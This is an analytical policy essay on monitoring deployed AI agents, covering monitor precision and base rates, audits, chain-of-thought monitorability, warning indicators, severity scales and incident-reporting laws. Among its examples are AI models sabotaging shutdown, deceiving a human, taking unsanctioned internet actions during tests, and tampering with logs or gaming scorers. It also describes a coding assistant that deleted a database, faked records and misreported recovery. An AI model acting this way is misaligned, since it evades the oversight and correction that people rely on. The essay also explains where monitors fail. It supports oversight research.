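*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by which part of the record it sees, how often it checks, and how it turns what it sees into a suspicion score. The paper's AI monitors gave scores from 1 to 10, averaged over several readings. The paper also cites research in which monitors often did better when shown less of the record.

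Researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. In the harmful ones, either a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or a planted instruction hijacked the agent. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript at random, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored the harmful one higher about 95% of the time for split requests and 99% for hijackings. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did so only 52% of the time for hijackings, little better than chance.

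The company also has to choose the score threshold for raising an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) frames this as catching as many bad events as possible within a fixed limit on false alarms. It criticises a common measure of monitor quality, similar to the percentages above, because it averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. It also points out that a company can stay within its overall limit while far exceeding it for one group. For example, a monitor that rarely flags most customers might flag security researchers constantly.

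Finally, a flag triggers an automatic safeguard or goes to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the company would slow the system, pause less important agents or add staff. Under this scheme, software can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and people review the rest. The company would also track how long flags wait and how long reviewers spend on each one.

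### Unusual activity and harmful activity

Statistical monitors find rare events, most of which are harmless. The refund agent's records will look very odd on the day an airline goes bankrupt and thousands of customers ask for their money back.

Harmful actions can also look ordinary. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) discusses an incident at UK AISI, which ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The test environment already let them do more than the institute intended, so they did not have to escape from it. A monitor designed to detect only escapes would have missed these actions.

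Misbehaviour can become part of the baseline that an outlier detector uses. If a company's agents had already been making unsanctioned edits to a website for two months when the company measured normal activity, the detector would treat the edits as normal and might flag their absence if they stopped.

What counts as normal also changes with each new model and each new use. NIST describes AI systems as varying in unpredictable ways, and in 2025 it held three workshops with practitioners on the difficulties of monitoring them after release. The workshops led to the report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the difficulties it identifies include detecting gradual changes in a model's behaviour and combining logs scattered across several systems.

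A company might weaken its monitoring in response to a rise in false alarms. Suppose a new model works in longer sessions and uses more tools, so the share of its harmless sessions that the monitor flags rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Reviewers now have about three times as many flags to check. The quickest remedy is to raise the threshold for flagging a session until the number of flags returns to its old level, but the monitor will then probably miss more of the bad sessions. Because the reviewers' workload would look the same as before the upgrade, managers might not realise that the monitoring had weakened.

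A safer approach would be to run the old and new models on the same tasks before release and test the monitor on both. This would not cover uses that customers invent after release. In the first weeks, the company could rely more on strict rules, which don't need a baseline, and relax them as it gathers data. However, Japan AISI warns that fixed responses to a system whose behaviour changes can cause excessive downtime.

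### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when bad events are rare. The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any real company. Suppose agents run 100 million sessions a day and 10 of them are truly bad, a base rate of one in 10 million. The monitor's recall is 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 100,000 harmless sessions. Its precision is:

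9 ÷ (9 + 100,000) ≈ 0.009%

Roughly one flag in 11,000 is correct. If each flag took five minutes to review, a day's flags would take about 8,300 hours, or more than a thousand people working eight-hour days. A reviewer who handled 100 flags a day would see a true one about every 111 working days, and would reasonably expect the next flag to be false.

For any monitor, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

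precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

To reach 10% precision with 9 true flags a day, the monitor could raise at most 81 false flags a day. That is a false-positive rate of about 8 in 10 million, more than a thousand times lower than before. Improving recall would hardly help, since catching every case would add only one true flag.

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits how useful an intrusion detector can be, and that the rate it needs may be too low to achieve.

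Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually costs some recall. A monitor that scores sessions out of 10 might perform like this on the same traffic (the rates are invented):

| Lowest score that raises an alarm | Recall | False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 1% | 9.8 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
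| 9 | 60% | 0.001% | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

A company with ten reviewers could probably keep up only at the highest threshold, so it would miss four bad sessions a day. The company might be right to accept this, but a regulator should know that it has accepted those misses.

The base rate also explains why a monitor's results on a test set can be a poor guide to its performance in real use. About half the transcripts in the main split-request set used by Pramod and colleagues were harmful. On data like that, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99.9%. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid precision-based scores and report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They allow a rate of up to 10%, which is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a 10% rate on 100 million sessions a day would produce 10 million false flags daily.

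Monitoring works much better where misbehaviour is common. In UK AISI's challenge, misbehaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The monitor in the example would on average flag 9 of those 10 runs, and most likely none of the harmless ones. A company should therefore focus much of its effort where it expects misbehaviour, such as in very hard tests of models without their usual safeguards. In ordinary traffic, it can look for sessions that need closer review. OpenAI's LASER method, for example, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the data most worth examining.

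How much a company gains by focusing its monitoring on risky activity depends on how much this raises the base rate of misbehaviour. If it could identify a fifth of its sessions that contained nearly all the bad ones, the base rate among those sessions would be about five times higher, but the monitor's precision would still be below 0.05%.

### Adding a second reviewer

Companies can reduce false alarms by passing every flag to a second reviewer, such as a more capable AI model that would be too expensive to run on all activity. Suppose this reviewer has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It would confirm about 8 of the 9 true flags and 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones. Precision would rise to about 0.8%, and a team of ten or eleven people could read the remaining flags.

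This calculation assumes that the two make independent errors. The reviewer's 1% rate may come from tests on ordinary sessions, but the sessions it now sees have already fooled one monitor. If they contain something that also confuses the reviewer, it will reject far fewer of them:

| Arrangement | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
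| With a reviewer that makes independent errors | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| With a reviewer that repeats half of the monitor's false alarms | 8 | 50,000 | 0.016% |

Shared misses are more dangerous. A reviewer that reads only flagged sessions cannot find the one bad session a day that the monitor misses. The company could have the reviewer read unflagged sessions as well. If the reviewer's misses were unrelated to the monitor's, it would find that session nine times in ten, and overall recall would rise to 99%. If both missed the same sessions, recall would stay at 90%, and the company would have about a million more false flags to deal with each day.

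The problem becomes worse if misbehaviour takes a form that neither model recognises. Both could have 90% recall on every past test and still miss all ten of the day's bad sessions. This seems especially likely if they are versions of the same model, or if the company developed both using the same examples. The ten sessions may also share a cause, in which case the monitor may well catch all or none of them.

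A reviewer that uses different evidence would help. For example, one monitor might read the agent's actions while separate software watches network traffic. UK AISI describes a test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve, in which a model's persistent attempts to cheat triggered a security alert in the institute's own systems. Such an alert doesn't depend on an AI monitor recognising what the model was trying to do.

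Human reviewers can be a useful independent check, but not if they have learned to dismiss flags. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests adding known failures to the reviewers' queue and recording how many they catch. If one flag in 50 were planted, someone who reviewed 100 flags a day would see two planted cases. This would let the company measure how reliably reviewers catch failures, and it would give reviewers a reason to stay alert.

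### What a clean audit proves

A company might also have auditors read a random sample of sessions, and then report that they found nothing wrong. If a share p of all sessions is bad, the chance that n random sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

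If an audit of 10,000 sessions finds no misbehaviour, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of bad sessions is about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. For a company with 100 million sessions a day, the audit could not rule out as many as 30,000 bad sessions a day.

The audit is good evidence against widespread misbehaviour but provides almost none against rare misbehaviour. If 10 sessions a day are bad, a sample of 10,000 has about a one in a thousand chance of including any of them. An auditor who drew a new sample every day would find a bad session roughly once every three years. To show with the same confidence that there were no more than 10 bad sessions a day, auditors would have to read about 30 million sessions and find no bad ones.

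The limit also depends on auditors recognising every bad session they read. If they recognise only half, it doubles to 60,000 a day. It applies only to the group of sessions they sampled from, so a clean sample of customers' sessions sets no limit on misbehaviour in the company's internal tests, where most of the known incidents of 2026 occurred. If a company chooses the sessions that look most suspicious, it may find many more problems, but it can't use the same formula to set a limit for all its traffic.

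Random audits can't measure a monitor's recall at these rates either. To estimate recall, a company needs to know about bad sessions that the monitor missed, and the example has one among nearly 100 million unflagged sessions. So most companies will have to test monitors on cases they have made up or found by other means. UK AISI used examples that staff had identified by hand to test a monitor that detects cheating. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

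A monitor's measured performance can vary widely with the made-up cases used to test it. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A recall figure is therefore of little use without a description of the test cases.

### Less informative reasoning

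Many AI monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, often called its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that monitoring this reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone in almost every setting it studied. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said its reasoning monitor would likely have caught the activity behind the Hugging Face attack if it had been running.

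This reasoning is becoming less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some have weakened faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI bases this on two indirect measures that it calls imperfect, but UK AISI's tests also suggest that monitoring is becoming harder.

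A company could easily overlook the effect on its own monitoring. If recall in the example fell by half, to 45%, the monitor would flag four or five bad sessions a day instead of nine, and the total number of flags would fall from about 100,009 to 100,005. That change is too small to notice in the daily total, so a company has to repeat its recall tests with every new model.

In May, UK AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked well for the AI systems of the time, though many of the properties these techniques depend on were not routinely tracked. The 25 experts it interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring a system's actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If it isn't enough, companies that depend on readable reasoning will need other evidence to replace it, and UK AISI found that the emerging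 methods were not yet mature enough to provide this.

### Detection delay

The delay between a bad action and a decision about it includes the time it takes for the log to reach the monitor, for the monitor to process it, and for somebody to open the resulting flag. A monitor that runs once an hour adds 30 minutes on average, even if it processes the logs instantly.

The wait for a person to review a flag can grow much longer. Suppose 1,000 flags a day remain after the second reviewer, and staff can handle 900. The backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 9,000 after 90 days. If staff take flags in order, a new one then waits ten days, and the monitor's own speed makes almost no difference to the total delay.

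Pramod and colleagues measure whether monitors flag harmful behaviour in time. They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one simulated case, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless, and one at message 71 would come too late to prevent the harm. For requests split into innocent-looking parts, the typical window lasted 10 messages, and all of their monitors were poor at flagging inside it. For hijackings, the typical window lasted only two messages, which would give a person about ten seconds to step in if each message took five seconds.

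That benchmark covers misuse and hijacking, but an agent acting on its own presents the same difficulty. Only an automatic block is fast enough, but blocking on every flag would interrupt 100,000 harmless sessions a day in the example. A company might reasonably block flagged actions that it can't undo, such as large payments, and let the others continue until someone has reviewed them.

A monitor can also wait for more evidence before alerting staff. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait before responding to an alarm, given how rarely an alarm means a real intruder. Suppose the monitor checks each session at two different points and alerts staff only if it flags both. If its errors at the two points were independent, about 8 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, a precision of 7.5%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because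 a harmless session that looks suspicious once will often look suspicious again. Waiting would also let real misbehaviour continue until the second check.

After its own incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it could monitor them in real time. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that this monitoring is now in place, along with tighter limits on internet access. Real-time review is easier for a limited number of tests than for a product with millions of users, and trouble is also more likely in the tests.

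### Patterns across several companies

When several companies combine their records, weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose one kind of odd behaviour normally occurs about once a month at each of ten companies. One month, each company sees two cases. A company that expects one case will see two or more about 26% of the time by chance, so none of them has much reason to investigate. Together they have 20 cases where they would expect 10. If the cases are independent, a total of 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

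If the companies all use the same model, its developer could notice the increase, provided it can see its customers' activity. Nobody can see all the companies' activity when they use models from different developers or run open-weight models on their own computers. A task can also pass between agents belonging to several organisations, each of which logs a part that looks harmless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tools that let reviewers search and reconstruct activity across many agents, but these tools can't include records that another organisation doesn't share.

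Somani and colleagues urge governments to improve information sharing, but adding up companies' figures is useful only if they count the same things. If one company counts every blocked action and another counts only those that reached an outside system, a rise in the total might only mean that the first company has gained customers. Companies could share counts and short descriptions without sharing whole logs, which raise separate questions of access and privacy.

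### The figures a regulator should ask for

A regulator can learn a good deal about a company's monitoring from five figures, provided they describe the monitors and thresholds it really uses:

| Figure | What to ask | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of sessions does a monitor read, counting internal use and tests? | The company leaves out internal systems, or counts a session as covered when the monitor read only the final answer |
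| Measured recall | What share of known bad test sessions did the monitor flag, and where did the test sessions come from? | The test sessions are easier to spot than real misbehaviour |
| False-positive rate | What share of harmless sessions does it flag, overall and for each main use? | A low average conceals a high rate in one group |
| Time to detection | How long passes between the first bad action and the flag, typically and in the slowest cases? | The figure leaves out everything the company never detected |
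| Time to review | How long passes between the flag and a person's decision, and how old is the oldest flag in the queue? | Reviewers close flags quickly without reading them properly |

A monitor's coverage and recall need to be considered together. If a monitor reads 80% of sessions and catches 90% of the bad ones it reads, the company catches 72% overall, assuming bad sessions are no more common among those it doesn't read. That assumption may be much too generous. If OpenAI is right about its reasoning monitor, the failure before the Hugging Face attack was in coverage, and measuring the monitor's recall would not have revealed it.

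Companies already publish some of this information. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators for monitoring that relies on visible reasoning, including the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses and how much seeing the reasoning improves detection. In disclosures up to mid-October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported all five, but each indicator was reported by at least one of them, which suggests that reporting is feasible. Most of the results come from the companies' private tests, however, so outsiders would struggle to repeat them or compare companies. Davies and Bearman want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification body, to repeat their audit with deeper access.

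A regulator could also have an evaluator add test sessions to a company's traffic without telling the company's reviewers when. Suppose the company had reported 90% recall, but its monitor flagged only 12 of 20 test sessions. A monitor with 90% recall would flag so few less than once in a thousand tries, so probably either the company's own test cases were easier or the monitor had become worse since the company ran them.

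## Warning indicators and severity scales

Even if a regulator receives good monitoring figures from every company, someone still has to decide when those figures justify a warning. Intelligence agencies have long made similar decisions about military threats, using a method called indications and warning. Analysts choose observable signs of a threat in advance, agree on what each sign should trigger, and watch for them.

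US analysts developed the warning indicator method early in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of equipment. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applied it to loss of control over AI. In the institute's terms, an indicator is a sign that analysts expect might appear, such as a model copying its parameters to an outside server. An indication is evidence that the sign has appeared, such as a log of the transfer. Choosing indicators before an event makes it harder to dismiss an inconvenient sign afterwards.

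Preparations for war usually take weeks and are hard to hide, but an AI agent can do damage within minutes of the first sign of trouble, and the damaging action may itself be the first sign. The institute accepts that AI systems may act too fast for people to respond. For AI, the method will therefore probably give better warning of the next incident than of one already under way.

### Seven indicators and their evidence

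The institute chose its indicators after four closed-door meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts. It supports them with eleven sets of evidence, which include these examples:

| Indicator | What to watch for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply | In tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took fewer covert actions when they recognised that they were being evaluated |
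| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting people who are easy to influence | Models trained on user feedback learned to target vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with the rest |
| Deception | Causing false beliefs through false statements or omissions | In a test, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots |
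| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or data beyond what people allowed | None assigned |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that worked in training but was not the intended one | An agent learned a game in which a coin always lay at the far right, and kept running right when researchers moved the coin |
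| Drift | Gradually becoming less reliable or safe after release | Stanford and Berkeley researchers found changes in ChatGPT's behaviour over time |

The institute says all seven indicators have already appeared, but it assigns none of its evidence to unauthorised resource acquisition. Some of its cases would fit, such as GPT-4 recruiting a human helper. A few months later, this indicator best described the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

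Some of the other classifications are loose. One study found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code, and the institute counts this as goal misgeneralisation. But it also notes that models learn flaws from public code, which would explain the result without any mistaken goal.

If every indicator has already appeared somewhere, officials learn little from checking whether one has appeared. They need to know how often each one appears, where, and with what effect.

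### Five levels above a baseline

The institute's warning levels are meant to answer those questions. It modelled them on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications, even in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
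| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system has pursued misaligned goals by itself, with effects that cascade across connected systems or critical infrastructure |

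In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the three authors, says reversibility distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4. People can still reverse the situation at Level 3, but their ability to do so may be starting to break down at Level 4.

The authors declined to say which level applied in February 2026. Their evidence seems to rule out anything below Level 2, since it includes an incident in real use and several findings of deception.

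### Placing the deleted database on the scale

In 2025, a coding assistant wiped a company's production database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said the company could not restore the original data, which delayed the recovery.

The institute calls the case isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But it also finds the indicators of deception, self-preservation and scheming, along with concealment and obvious harm, and these match most of the Level 4 criterion. The institute separates the parts of that criterion with semicolons, so it isn't clear whether an incident must meet all of them or only one.

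| Fact | Level it suggests | Why it was uncertain at first |
|---|---|---|
| The incident was isolated | 2 | The company could not see whether other customers had the same problem |
| The company could restore its data | 3 or lower | The assistant said it could not |
| The assistant created fake records | 4, if the purpose was to hide the deletion | The records were designed to pass validation checks |
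| Three indicators appeared together | 4 | Two of the three depend on why the assistant acted as it did |

The institute infers that the assistant hid its mistake to avoid correction or shutdown. That is possible, but a system that invents data to fill gaps and finish a task might leave much the same records. In that case, only deception remains, and the case for Level 4 is much weaker. The criteria would be better without motive, which the US and EU definitions also leave out.

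Another problem is that an incident's setting and its content can suggest different levels. The Hugging Face attack belongs at Level 1 by setting because the agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, but its content looks more like Level 4, since hundreds of agents harmed a real company and tampered with their own logs. Most of the other well-known incidents of 2026 also began in tests. The institute could fix this fairly easily by treating any incident that reaches an outside party as real use.

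### No agreed threshold for an emergency

Somani and colleagues at RAND pointed out in July 2025 that there was no clear threshold for an emergency response. This reflects wider disagreement. They found that AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and that experts had not agreed on the best warning signs. The institute's levels fill part of this gap, but none of them specifies a response, so an official who concluded that the world had reached Level 4 would still have to work out whom to contact.

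In US guidance from October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA told companies to set their own indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses. The agencies suggested considering the agent's actions and their impact on internal or external systems, and listed severity scores as future work.

The agencies do not appear to have published any severity scores by early December. NIST's 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the agency's next priorities, including updated response guidelines and better information sharing, but not severity scores. The list comes from a May workshop, so the agencies may still be working on the scores. Until they publish them, one company may rate an incident "severe" that another would rate "moderate".

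Scales that measure only harm are a poor way to track loss of control. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, and an AI model rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic in each one. If an agent disabled its monitor but hurt nobody, the incident would be rated negligible in every category, even though a regulator would want to know about it.

### Triggers for an international response

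*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs coordination between countries. Applying them leads to a decision to escalate the incident, issue an alert or take no international action.

Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation, even before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model's weights leaving the developer's control, and the developer losing control of the system. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think immediate escalation is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. For example, a developer may know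 that a model's weights have been stolen but not what the thieves are doing with them.

Smaller incidents count together if they share a root cause and occur within a set period. Gomez and colleagues borrow this rule from the EU's digital resilience rules for finance, which require firms to combine related incidents. One of their examples is the non-consensual sexual images that users made with the chatbot Grok. No single image would have justified an international response, but users made about 6,700 an hour at the peak.

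Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. They classed only one incident as loss of control, and it led to an alert rather than escalation. In that incident, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so it would have been difficult to say which developer, if any, had lost control.

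The Grok case also shows that combining incidents still requires judgement, because someone had to decide that moderate harm of several kinds amounted to severe harm. The case passed the severity test once Gomez and colleagues considered the images together, but they report that it never rose above 3 out of 5 in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions.

One company's records may be enough to reveal a single severe loss of control, though in the Hugging Face case OpenAI would have met the trigger only on 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. Detecting a pattern of incidents often requires records from several companies. Before the Hugging Face attack began, OpenAI's agents had edited the German wiki, breached the Medicare portal and apparently attacked RubyGems, and one of Anthropic's had filed a visa application. If both companies had noticed and reported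 these incidents promptly, an authority could have seen up to four cases of agents under test or in training acting on live websites. It could then have asked every developer to check its test environments.

Even complete records from every developer would miss some patterns. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered some state influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems. A body that monitors for patterns would therefore need a way to receive tips from outside the industry.

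Some harms build up continuously and have no single event to report. For these, Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal rate and escalating abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. The same approach might suit passive loss of control, using staff's results in reliance drills as the rate. This requires a reliable baseline, which hardly anyone has yet.

### How far to trust a warning level

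A level based on known incidents will be too low whenever incidents stay hidden. On 1 July 2026 the public knew that someone had attacked RubyGems, but not that AI agents were apparently responsible, and did not know about the wiki, the visa application or the Medicare portal. An analyst who set the level that day would not have counted any of these four as AI incidents. Verma, who helped design the scale, made a related point in December when she wrote that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see.

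Suppose outsiders learn of 30% of incidents within three months, and a level requires at least two known incidents. If four incidents occur and each comes to light independently, the chance that outsiders know of at least two is:

1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 35%

The official level would most likely stay too low. It could also rise just because companies had improved their monitoring or become more candid. Whoever publishes the level should therefore also publish an estimate of how much activity is checked.

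Models that behave better when they recognise a test will look safer in the laboratory than they are. An artificial test can also exaggerate a danger. Some models in the shutdown experiments, for example, resisted less often once researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority. Analysts may also watch for the wrong behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to trick an automated scorer. The institute mentions this kind of gaming but does not make it a separate indicator, so an analyst who concentrated on resistance to shutdown could easily have missed the danger.

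A severity level changes nothing unless someone has to act on it. A useful rule would name the person, the action and the deadline. For example, if two developers report the same kind of unauthorised access within 30 days, the regulator might have to contact both within a day and ask other developers to search their records within a week.

The best argument for agreeing on severity levels in advance is that it saves time in a crisis. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a writer with five years' experience in emergency humanitarian response, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. Governments would rather not debate that question during the emergency. In the Australian case, the Prime Minister's office heard of the breach days after officials had confirmed the vulnerability. A rule that any breach of a government system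 by an AI agent must be reported to a named official the same day would probably have removed most of that delay.

A severity scale only works if people can apply its criteria quickly. Otherwise they will argue about whether an incident meets Level 4 instead of what to do about it. The EU's financial rules use measures that a firm can check within hours or days, such as whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts longer than 24 hours. Gomez and Machado recommend testing thresholds on real incidents before a crisis. A regulator could give several officials only the facts available on the first day of the Hugging Face attack or the database deletion, and ask each to assign a level. If their answers differed widely, the criteria would need rewriting.

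## Duties to report incidents to government

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, finds that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the developers themselves. The EU and California already had reporting laws in force, but both laws mainly require reports of incidents that have caused serious harm, and most of the year's incidents had not caused such harm.

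| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for 24-hour reports a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
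| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and has a 72-hour deadline. Fischer and Presta find that New York and Illinois define an incident in essentially the same way as California, so California's wording will soon matter in three states.

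The EU can impose much larger fines than California. Under the EU maximum reported in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), a company with $20 billion in annual sales could be fined $600 million. California could seek at most $1 million for one violation, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring it.

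### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Loss of control isn't one of the four categories. If a model copied itself to an outside server and did nothing more, the provider would struggle to fit the event into any of them, even though most people would find it alarming.

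The code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it agree to these deadlines for a first report:

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

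The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This lets a company give notice before it finishes investigating. OpenAI failed to give Australia such early notice.

The Act's own definition has no equivalent to the second row of the table. The European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidance, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding. Companies that signed the code may therefore have promised to report break-ins that the law doesn't require them to report, while a company that refused to sign could argue that it has to report only once one of the four harms has occurred.

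### What counts as a critical safety incident in California

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident it defines concern loss of control.

The first is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". One injured person is enough, but the injury must be physical and must already have happened. The law does not define "loss of control".

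The other covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception need not hurt anyone, but it must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The two remaining parts cover tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user.

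Under these thresholds, a developer would probably have nothing to report if an agent escaped and did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer. The 24-hour rule also applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer discovers that an escaped agent is interfering with hospital equipment but has not yet harmed a patient, the first part of the definition does not require the developer to warn an authority until someone is injured. The deception part might require a warning sooner, but only if the agent had deceived the developer.

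The law's narrowness has some advantages. Companies can tell fairly easily whether someone has died or been injured, and California will not receive thousands of reports about trivial events. The law also partly addresses risks inside companies. The state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But these summaries cover possible harms, so they are a poor substitute for reports of actual incidents.

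### Federal requests without a federal law

The US federal government has made several requests for incident reports since September 2026, but none of them has the force of a statute.

In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Audits might lead companies to find more incidents, but agreeing to audits does not commit companies to reporting what they find.

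In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The demand therefore came before there was a settled way to comply. "Immediately" could also mean right after the first alert or right after an investigation ends, so two companies acting in good faith could differ by weeks in when they report.

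NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance the day after that meeting. The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Hoefer reports that the agencies provide channels for companies to tell all three about control incidents and near misses. The agencies also want companies to reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report.

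All of these recommendations are voluntary, but CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments where companies test AI models.

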